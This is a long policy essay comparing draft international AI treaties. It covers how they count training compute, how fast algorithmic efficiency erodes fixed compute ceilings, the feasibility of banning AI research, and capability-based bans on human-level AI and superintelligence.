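Scher and colleagues do not count the operations used to generate training data towards the total. Yet they evidently regard generating data as part of building a powerful model, since they list it elsewhere in the same article among the "methods used to create frontier models", a phrase they define for use in their research restrictions.

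### Fuller counting rules

European and American legislators needed counting rules for their thresholds, and several are more complete than those in the draft treaties. The AI Act's threshold refers to the cumulative computation that went into a model. The European Commission considers it impossible to list every relevant activity, so its general rule is to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. The Commission applies this full count only when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. For ordinary models, where less is at stake, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. This is close to MIRI's definition, which Scher and colleagues use for a ban.

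Under California's rule, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York adopted nearly the same words when it amended its RAISE Act in 2026, according to the New York State Senate's text. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Aguirre's method, in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, is the most far-reaching. He starts from a "compute causal graph", which includes every computation that could have changed a given output if its own result had been different. This covers computations by other models whose outputs went into the training data, and by the models that produced data for those models. The chain ends where a human made a significant change to the material.

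| Text | Later training of the same model | Discarded trials | Merged models | Training of a teacher model | Generating synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Probably counts | Unclear | Probably counts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Scher and colleagues | Each run has its own total | Count only in large hyperparameter searches | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count, except perhaps in reinforcement learning and self-play |
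| European Commission | Counts | Do not count | Counts | Does not count | Counts unless the data is public |
| California and New York | Counts | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Aguirre | Counts | Do not count if a human discards them | Counts | Counts | Counts |

### Successive runs on one model

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²³ operations and then post-trains it three times, using 9 × 10²² operations each time. The total is 1.17 × 10²⁴ operations, but on a plain reading of the MIRI draft the company has broken no limit, because the pre-training is below the draft's ceiling and each later run is below its separate 10²³ limit on post-training. Inspectors could use their discretion to refuse the second or third run, but the definitions would not require them to. Under California's rule, the counted total would exceed 10²⁴. It probably would under Miotti's draft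 too, because all four runs went into developing the same system.

California has moved from counting fine-tuning runs separately to adding them together. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a model above the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a new regulated model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Two fine-tuning runs of 2 × 10²⁵ would each have fallen short of that, but under the wording of SB 53 they count together.

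A treaty could not simply copy SB 53, however, because some models have already used far more than 10²⁴ operations. If their past training counted, even a small adjustment to correct a fault would be unlawful. The simplest fix would be to keep both of MIRI's limits but apply the lower one to the total compute used for post-training since the treaty took effect.

The rule should also count compute that later developers add to a model. New York's text counts modifications that "the developer" applies to a preceding model, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a second company that downloads the model and continues training. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. With an original run of 9 × 10²³, a second company could add almost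 3 × 10²³ without reaching that threshold, and the model's total would approach 1.2 × 10²⁴. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for a ceiling. Aguirre adds the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the base model's total regardless of who did the work.

### Failed runs and wasted operations

Large training runs sometimes go wrong. Suppose a run becomes unstable after 7 × 10²³ operations, and the engineers return to a copy saved at 5 × 10²³ and train for another 4 × 10²³. The finished model results from 9 × 10²³ operations, but the chips performed 1.1 × 10²⁴.

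The European Commission would probably use the lower figure, because it excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data. Aguirre likewise excludes trial models that a human judged and discarded. Under MIRI's definition, the whole episode is arguably one computational process, so the higher figure would apply. The developer might answer that there were two runs, because the first attempt ended when the engineers abandoned it.

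Excluding wasted operations is fairer, because they contributed nothing to the model, but it is also harder to police. Inspectors can count the operations the chips performed, but they would have to rely on the developer's records to decide which were useful. Excluding the waste seems right for a reporting duty. For a ban, it would be better to count every operation performed on a model and let the technical body make exceptions for genuine accidents.

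Aguirre's test draws a strange distinction between selection by a person and selection by a program. If an engineer trains ten models and keeps the best, the compute for the other nine does not count, but if a program makes the choice, all ten count because they lie within the causal graph of the result. The surviving model is equally good either way, and a developer could easily have an engineer approve the program's choice. The Commission is also inconsistent about selection. When a developer generates 100 samples of data and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because all of it was needed to find the ten. The same argument would apply to choosing the best of ten models, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such rule.

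Whether wasted compute counts also depends on what Miotti means by the "compute required to develop" a system, which could be the compute a developer spent or the least that would have sufficed. Two passages favour the amount spent. He defines compute as resources "used" to train, validate, deploy and run AI, and his article on emergency plans mentions stopping a run when it "crosses" the ceiling, which can only happen as operations accumulate. But in Article III he predicts that dangerous systems will "require fewer computing resources over time" as algorithms improve, and there "require" plainly refers to the least compute that is enough at a given date.

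The ceiling would be unworkable if it depended on the minimum number of operations needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce this number threefold each year, so a model that took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train would require about 7 × 10²³ a year later. Because Miotti's draft bans possession as well as development, keeping the same model would be a violation in the first year and lawful in the second. An inspector also could not establish the minimum, because training an equally good model with fewer operations would show only that the minimum was no higher than that new number. Replacing "required" with "used" would settle the question.

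Miotti's definition would also give a developer close to the ceiling a reason to test less, because it counts the resources used to validate (test) a model. The Commission and MIRI avoid this by excluding evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

### Merged models

Developers can combine several models into one by averaging their parameters. Suppose a company averages five models that each took 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The averaging takes only a few operations per parameter, or fewer than 10¹² for a model with 100 billion parameters. Under the MIRI draft, no run comes near the ceiling, because averaging changes the parameters without any search or learning. The European Commission would count the training of all five models, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. It also counts an existing model's training when a developer uses that model's parameters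 as the starting point for a new one.

Averaging tends to work well only when the models descend from a common parent, which complicates the sum. Suppose the parent took 8 × 10²³ operations and each of the five variants another 5 × 10²². Together they took 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations, but adding up the full totals of the five variants would count the parent five times and give 4.25 × 10²⁴. Aguirre's method avoids this because his causal graph is a set of computations, and each appears in it once. A treaty that adopted the Commission's rule would need to specify that each computation counts only once.

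### Distillation and synthetic data

The counting rules disagree most about distillation. Suppose a company trains a small "student" model with 5 × 10²³ operations on text that a larger "teacher" model, gpt-oss-120B, generated for the purpose. Training the teacher took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under MIRI's definition the student's total is 5 × 10²³, and the European Commission also leaves out the teacher's training. Aguirre includes it, which brings the student's total to 5.5 × 10²⁴, eleven times as much.

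Counting the teacher in full probably overstates what the student gained, since a small model rarely acquires everything a large one can do. It also causes a problem at a low ceiling, because much of the text on the web now comes from AI models. Unless someone has significantly edited that text, Aguirre's chain includes the training of the models that wrote it. With a ceiling of 10²⁴, a student project that trained a tiny model on recent web pages could be unlawful. Aguirre's own ceiling of 10²⁷ leaves more room, though training on text from a dozen models of 10²⁶ each would exceed that too.

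According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. This rule avoids adding the teacher's operations to the student's. But at the rental price that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so a treaty would need a much lower dollar threshold.

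The original act also defined distillation loosely, as the use of a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This leaves room for dispute about a student that does nearly as well as its teacher on some tasks and badly on others. The definition also excluded a teacher the same size as the student. In the New York State Senate's text, the original act counted only the cost of the "final training run", which left out earlier attempts. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped both the distillation rule and the cost measure.

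The MIRI draft could also control distillation through its list of approved techniques, which are the only ones allowed in runs above 10²² operations. The technical body could leave distillation off the list or allow it only from small teacher models. Inspectors would have some chance of noticing a violation because the developer must give them its training data and code. This would work better than changing how the total is calculated, provided that the list stated whose outputs a developer may use.

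Even if the teacher's own training is left out, producing the data can take more compute than training on it. By the usual estimate, training a large language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. About two are for the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and four are for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. Generating a token takes only the forward pass. If a developer uses a model of the same size to generate ten tokens for each one it keeps, generation takes about twenty operations per parameter for each token kept, and training takes about six.

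A student model whose training takes 9 × 10²³ operations would then need another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate its training text. MIRI would count only the training, for a total of 9 × 10²³. The Commission would also count the text generation, including the forward passes for discarded data, for a total of 3.9 × 10²⁴.

The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can obtain, because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. That is sensible for text that a developer collects from the web, but in a treaty it would let a developer use an enormous amount of compute to generate data, publish the data and leave that compute out of the total. Having to share the data with rivals is some deterrent in a market, but a government determined to train a forbidden model might not mind. The exception should cover only data that the developer and its partners had no part in producing.

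SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count only the original training run and later modifications, and do not mention synthetic data. A treaty should fill this gap by following the Commission's approach, but with a narrower exception.

### Checking the count

The Commission allows developers to estimate compute in either of two ways. The first works from the hardware, multiplying chips by speed and running time, with an allowance for the share of peak speed that they achieved. The second uses the design of the model. For many large language models it comes to

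C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens used in training. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

Inspectors are more likely to start with the hardware, because chips are easier to observe than training data, but the total they calculate then depends on the number format. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. At the chips' 16-bit speed and 50% use, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If the developer had done all the work in 8 bits, at twice the speed, the same hours would give 1.3 × 10²⁴. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours could not tell whether the run exceeded MIRI's ceiling. To be safe, inspectors applying MIRI's rule would have to assume the shortest format the chips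 support until the developer proved otherwise. Counting in 32-bit units, as Miotti does, would avoid this difficulty if conversion went by bit length. The 8-bit run has twice as many operations, but each would count for half as much, so both totals would be about 3.3 × 10²³.

The two methods can also be used to check each other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, list agreement between the methods as one way of verifying a declared run. If the chips could have performed 9 × 10²³ operations and the declared model accounts for only 4 × 10²³, the developer has to explain the rest. The hardware figure will tend to be higher than the design figure even for an honest developer, because training programs often compute intermediate results twice to save memory, and the Commission excludes the repetition. Erben and colleagues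 also warn that estimates are harder for models with complex designs, and they call for standard methods.

The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the truth. Neither Miotti nor Scher and colleagues allow for error. With the Commission's margin, a company that honestly reported 8 × 10²³ might have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁴ and unknowingly broken a 10²⁴ ceiling. If the treaty put the risk of error on the developer, a careful company would plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²³. If it put the risk on the inspectors, they could not prove a violation until a run's estimated total exceeded about 1.43 × 10²⁴.

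## Keeping a fixed ceiling effective as algorithms improve

A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations becomes weaker over time even if every party respects it. Researchers keep finding better ways to design a network, choose its training data and adjust its parameters, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. If that number falls by a factor of r each year, developers will need F times fewer operations after

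t = log F ÷ log r

years. At r = 3, a hundredfold saving takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would weaken the MIRI draft in two ways. A run of 10²² operations, the largest the draft allows without approval, would produce a model as good as one trained today with 10²⁴, the most the draft normally allows. An approved run at that 10²⁴ ceiling would match one of today's runs of 10²⁶. The second change is more worrying because the ceiling is meant to prevent runs of that size.

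### Estimates of the rate

The MIRI draft's figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text in two standard collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a 2.8× reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. The study covers only pre-training.

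The figure of 6× comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the benchmark scores of many models on a common scale and assumes that capability C depends on training compute T as follows:

C = k × log₁₀ T + b

Here k is the gain from ten times more compute, and b captures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need 10^(Δb/k) times fewer operations for the same capability. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot, and the researchers estimated it from only 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama family. As a check, they looked for models that matched earlier ones using fewer operations. This gave yearly reductions in compute of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but they consider this method "quite unreliable".

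The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, published a month after the draft. He took a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he plotted the least compute anyone had used to reach it as new models came out between 2023 and 2025, and fitted a line. The median slope was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines he judged more reliable was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

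| Yearly saving | Source | Time until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run | Time until a 10²¹ run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The last column applies to the Miotti draft, which requires regulation only above 10²¹ operations.

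After weighing the other evidence, Scher expects 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The ceiling he helped to draft has a threefold margin below DeepSeek-V3, which would last only about four and a half months at that rate.

Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The hundredfold saving would then take two years, or between 1.2 and 6.6 years across the interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of 3.22×, based on the falling price of using openly available models at a fixed score on a hard science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That is only indirect evidence, because it measures the price of running a model, while a treaty limits the compute used to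 train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) finds that three sources agree on a halving time of six to eight months. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because one source is Ho and colleagues' study, another uses the same kind of price data and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies differ mainly in what they count. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which has since become a large source of improvement. Scher included it, along with gains from distillation. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude distilled models from its main estimate. Scher's choice is better for judging a treaty, because the MIRI draft and any realistic alternative would leave many strong models in use as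 teachers.

Better data may also explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so efficiency gains of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between them, although their designs are fairly similar. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate much of it for the tasks they care about. The role of data affects what a research ban would have to cover.

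Some of the higher figures probably overstate real progress. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often do much more computation when they answer a question, which training totals leave out. The data are also thin. The slopes behind Scher's average range from about 9× to 30,000× a year. His method always picks the model with the least compute, so a single underestimate can set the trend. One of his lines begins with xAI's Grok 3, but about a week later Anthropic released a model with a similar score and much lower estimated compute, even though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Most slopes stayed high when he removed influential models one at a time, which is somewhat reassuring.

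The statistical models generally assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's reviewer, who wrote one of the studies that use these models, calls this assumption clearly false and reports a criticism that correcting it could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

Even so, the disagreement narrows when people make concrete predictions. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on Scher's index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicted that a year later the most efficient model to score 65 would need about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. A critic in the comments, who thought Scher's method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10²³. Under either prediction, developers could match a model that MIRI's ceiling would have forbidden in 2025 while staying well below the ceiling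 by September 2026.

All these estimates come from years when developers could train ever larger models, which a ceiling would prevent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. Developers moved from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and they found a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. In the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If progress is mostly of this kind, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the improvement of algorithms. But the paper extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, so drafters shouldn't rely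 on that slowdown.

Scher distinguishes between two kinds of progress. Catching up means reaching a known capability with less compute, and it tends to be fast because developers can learn from the first model and train on its outputs. Pushing the frontier forward means reaching a new capability with a given amount of compute. After a treaty took effect, developers could probably keep catching up with the strongest existing models at roughly the higher estimated rates. Once they had matched those models, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress might be considerably slower. The higher estimates therefore apply mainly to how soon small training runs could match today's models.

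### Changing the number

To keep a ceiling equally strict, governments would have to divide it every year by r, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves annually. After one year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3 × 10²³ if r is 3, and to 10²³ if r is 10.

Miotti expects the ceiling to need lowering. His treaty provides for a conference in Geneva one year after it takes effect and at least once a year afterwards, where the parties would "review" the ceiling and "discuss possible changes". The articles on the conference do not say how the parties would adopt a change. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so without a voting rule a reluctant state could keep the old ceiling. An international agency would later be responsible for adjusting the thresholds, but the treaty does not itself create one, so nobody would have a clear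 power to lower the ceiling in the meantime.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body can lower the ceiling immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus, so disagreement between the United States and China would restore the previous ceiling.

A veto-holder could therefore block a needed cut by withholding its agreement. It might do so because its companies had planned runs just below the old ceiling, or because it believed the other side had more efficient methods and would lose less. It might not even have to wait thirty days, because each council member can veto decisions of the technical body, and the draft doesn't specify whether that includes an emergency cut while it is in force. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could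 order the same cut again on the thirty-first day, which would make the council's approval pointless.

An emergency cut could also affect a run in progress. Suppose inspectors have approved a run of 8 × 10²³ operations, and it has used 5 × 10²³ when the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 3 × 10²³. The run is now over the limit and presumably has to stop. If the council fails to approve the cut, the developer can continue a month later with the same model and data. The draft needs a rule for runs approved before an emergency cut, but it doesn't have one.

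The veto matters less for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ because each of them also needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China blocked a cut to 3 × 10²³, the United States could instruct its inspectors to refuse every run above that size, and China could do the same to the United States. This would be a crude substitute for an agreed ceiling and would probably cause a quarrel, but it would prevent the larger runs.

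Runs below 10²², by contrast, need no approval, so a veto on lowering that threshold would leave them unrestricted. At the rates in the table, these runs would match today's 10²⁴ models after one to four years. The veto would therefore do the most damage at the lower threshold, and drafters should make that threshold easier to reduce.

Scher and colleagues consider the consensus rule an advantage because it stops governments from relaxing the thresholds under short-term pressure. But it makes tightening them just as hard, and an unchanged threshold becomes laxer every year as algorithms improve. The council can amend the main articles by consensus at any time, but a full review conference meets only every three years. In that time, algorithmic efficiency would improve 27-fold at 3× a year and more than 200-fold at 6×. The drafters concede that the interval may need to be shorter.

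A better rule would automatically lower the thresholds by a fixed factor each year unless the council agreed to stop the reduction, so a government that refused to agree would be left with the stricter number. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* already asks for thresholds that fall over time. The factor is hard to choose because estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from about 2× to 60×. A factor of three would be a defensible minimum, with the emergency power available if tests on approved models showed faster progress.

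Even with a perfect procedure for revising the ceiling, inspection would eventually be unable to enforce it. If algorithms improved 10× a year, the ceiling would have to fall to 10²² operations within two years. The drafters calculate that the 16 H100s that may stay outside monitored facilities can perform that many in about a week. Governments could then restrict smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next step. However, halving the group would offset only about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would one day be powerful enough for the prohibited training. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

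### The ban on research

That prospect is the main reason the MIRI draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such a restriction "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it necessary. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A conference that meets once a year might not learn of such a jump until companies were already using it. Scher and colleagues also fear that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less computation, in which case a ceiling on training runs would offer little protection.

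Article VIII of their draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or undermine verification. It says that this includes:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that "would significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for it;
- ways to train across scattered computers that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds;
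- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and no party could assist it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The article gives no criteria for choosing between the two classes. The division would have to answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, but the draft sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal.

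Research on specific applications is exempt if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The article's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

Miotti's draft contains no research ban. Its first article defines an "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that improves its capabilities, but the operative articles never use the term. The definition has no qualifiers like "significantly", so a prohibition based on it would be clearer than MIRI's, but it would also cover nearly everything that AI researchers do.

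### Three cases

Suppose a researcher invents an optimiser, the rule for adjusting each parameter during training, that reaches the same result with 20% fewer operations. Few people would call 20% a dramatic reduction, so the article seems to allow the research. But five such improvements in a year would cut the required compute about threefold, which is the whole trend that Scher and colleagues want to stop. Their commentary is stricter and says the prohibition must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the optimiser is allowed, depending on which text they relied on.

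The word "would" creates a second difficulty, because researchers must predict the effect before doing the work. Some methods help little in small experiments but a great deal in large runs, as the transformer did. The ceiling would prevent anyone from testing the optimiser at the scale where it might matter most. The drafters could replace the adverbs with a number, such as a 10% saving on a standard test, and apply it to the combined effect of related improvements. That would be precise, but laboratories would have an incentive to report savings just below the threshold.

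In the second case, a hospital trains a small model to diagnose illness from patients' notes. To improve its accuracy, the team develops a way to make the model check its reasoning, and finds that the model has also become much better at law and programming. The exemption depends on the research's effect, not its purpose, so the work loses its protection once this general improvement appears. Every party must set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, so the team could report the method, but it might then be unable to publish it.

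An exemption based on purpose would be easier for the hospital to follow but much easier to abuse, since a company could call general research medical. The effect test is better for safety, but the draft should protect people who report promptly from punishment. It should also specify how much general improvement is allowed. Article VIII's first paragraph exempts applied research unless it advances general abilities "toward ASI levels", while the second omits those words. A small general gain, far from superintelligence, would therefore be exempt under the first paragraph but not the second.

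The third case is a paper that shows how to cut an AI chip's electricity use by 10%. The chip design category sets no minimum improvement, so it appears to cover the paper. The drafters have reason to include small savings, because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide. However, the article's opening restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. The paper might be exempt if that condition applies to each category separately, but it is restricted whatever its effect if the categories are examples of what meets the condition. The drafters could add a sentence to say which reading is correct.

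The chip categories are probably the easiest to apply, but they are also the broadest. Many advances in manufacturing "AI-relevant" chips would also improve phones, since factories use some of the same processes for both. The drafters hope for negligible harm outside AI, but that seems hard to achieve with a category that covers these advances.

The categories also have gaps. The first refers to "methods for training", so it doesn't clearly cover techniques that get better answers from a finished model, although the commentary counts advances in inference as progress to be stopped. It also leaves unclear whether better data counts as a better method. Article II defines a wider phrase, "methods used to create frontier models", which expressly includes selecting and generating data, but Article VIII doesn't use it. If data accounts for much of recent progress, a company could hire thousands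 of people to write training examples and argue that this was not research. The list of approved techniques would cover some of this in runs above 10²², but not in smaller ones.

### Freedom, vagueness and detection

The ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research would seriously limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information on nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. They acknowledge that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Another of their precedents, US controls on cryptography as a military technology, ended for the private sector in 1996. This suggests that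 such controls can be hard to sustain once a technology has ordinary commercial uses, and AI already has many more of these than nuclear weapons design ever did.

Vague wording makes the loss of freedom worse. The draft requires penalties strong enough to deter, and its commentary says that these may need to be severe. A cautious scientist who cannot tell whether a project is lawful will abandon it, so the ban would stop much more than the drafters intend. They note that scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to avoid some dangerous genetic experiments. That precedent is encouraging, but the Asilomar guidelines were voluntary and identified particular kinds of experiment, which the phrase "materially advance" does not do.

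Detecting restricted research relies on monitoring people, because an algorithm leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. Article IX would have American and Chinese officials interview scientists who have worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields, and track where they are employed. Both countries would also place auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to frontier work. Interviewing that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and companies that make chips and chip equipment employ around a million. Monitoring all of them would be far more intrusive and would probably miss more.

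Interviews would work better against a private company than against a government. The researcher's home state may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, and someone working on that state's secret project would be unlikely to admit it with an official in the room. The draft partly makes up for this by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It also concedes that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. Such research is the hardest to detect and also the hardest to control with a compute ceiling.

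If AI systems do more of the research, interviews will reveal less. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence. Later models need to be assessed again, because it is harder to check what a model is working on than whether someone is training it.

An imperfect ban can still be useful. If it slowed progress from 3× to 1.7× a year, the hundredfold saving would take more than eight years instead of four. But the drafters envisage a halt that could last decades. To keep a 10²² run from matching today's 10²⁴ models for twenty years, governments would have to hold progress below about 26% a year, compared with the 200% implied by the lowest rate in the table. I think very few research bans could do that without reaching well beyond the leading laboratories, and the objections about freedom are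 strongest against bans that broad.

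## Bans defined by what a system can do

Several drafts also forbid systems with dangerous abilities, whatever methods their developers use. Because such a ban doesn't depend on a compute threshold, it does not weaken as algorithms improve, and it covers approaches to AI that need little computation. But it works only if someone can determine whether a system has the forbidden abilities.

| Text | What the system can do | Legal effect |
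|---|---|---|
| Miotti, human-level AI | "achieves human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", outside any narrow domain | Ban on development and use |
| Miotti, superintelligence | "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains" | Ban on development and use |
| Scher and colleagues, superintelligence | Is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | Ban on developing or deploying it, or seeking to |
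| *A Narrow Path* | Improves other AIs, can break out of its environment, is unbounded, or reaches superhuman level at general tasks | The plan's policies aim to rule out all four |
| *Keep the Future Human*, full AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Autonomously does "roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level" | Strict liability, and approval before training |
| *Keep the Future Human*, superintelligence | Far surpasses people in all domains, including their collective expertise | No separate ban, but compute limits meant to prevent it |

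Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence has no standard definition. He defines it as a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. MIRI's draft treaty instead defines it by the harm a system could do. The draft's definition is better for a treaty because a system that excelled at biology, hacking and persuasion but wrote bad music might be able to destroy humanity without meeting Bourgon's definition. The annotated text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same definition as the draft.

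A definition can also be precise and measurable but of little use for safety. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* mentions leaked documents that reportedly show OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. A system's earnings reveal very little about how dangerous it is.

### Whether Miotti's wording covers models already in use

Aguirre objects that AI has no single "human level". People differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, and AI systems have uneven abilities. In early 2025 they were far better than people at rapid arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning. Miotti does not specify whether the human in his definition is a typical adult, a professional or the best person in the world.

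If the human in Miotti's definition is a typical adult, the treaty would ban models that millions of people use. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that ChatGPT and its competitors had "reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks", which is nearly Miotti's definition word for word. He classed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as "human-competitive" systems, which some people call weak AGI. Leading models have improved a great deal since then. Miotti's Article II prohibits use as well as development and makes no exception for older systems, so on this reading each government would have to shut these services down when the treaty took effect.

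A government could answer that the parties cannot have meant this. The preamble says human-level AI should be created only in the future, once states are confident they can control it. Article II also allows companies to develop systems between the draft's two compute thresholds if they follow safety rules, and that permission would have little effect if most useful general models in that range were illegal anyway. A tribunal might well accept these arguments for models that existed when states signed. But the ban would then begin at some level of capability above those models, and the text does not specify that level.

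The problem would recur with new models. The two predictions about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp imply that by September 2026 a developer could match that model with at most 3 × 10²³ operations. The new model would probably be at least as capable as o1 or Claude 3.5. Its developer would be below the compute ceiling but arguably in breach of the ban on human-level AI.

If "human-level" meant the level of a top expert, the ban would not cover current chatbots. It also would not apply until a system matched the best people at many kinds of work, and by then the system might be able to automate much of AI research. A middle standard, such as the typical professional in each occupation on a list, would be clearer than either extreme, but the parties would have to write the list and agree on the tests.

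The definition of superintelligence has the same defect. Miotti names five domains that it may include: general problem-solving, social skills, planning and strategic thinking, scientific research, and AI development. A typical adult has never done scientific research or built an AI model, so a leading model in late 2026 would probably beat that person in both, and in general problem-solving too. Three domains out of five is "most", so by that comparison the model would be a superintelligence under the treaty. Compared with a leading scientist or diplomat, the same model would not qualify. "Most" is also hard to apply without a fixed list of domains, because anyone can change the proportion by dividing games into many domains and grouping all office work into one.

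Article II also bans "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, and a related clause requires states to report suspected ones to the UN Security Council. Miotti defines "dangerous" systems as human-level AI, superintelligence and anything that poses severe global or national security risks, but he does not define "highly dangerous". Each state may adopt its own rules based on benchmarks or particular capabilities, so two governments could ban different systems and both claim to comply. They would have to settle any dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, because the draft does not give any court or agency the final decision.

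*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence only. Such a narrow ban would be easier to reconcile with the continued use of today's models, provided the treaty compared AI with experts rather than the average person.

### MIRI's definition and three hard cases

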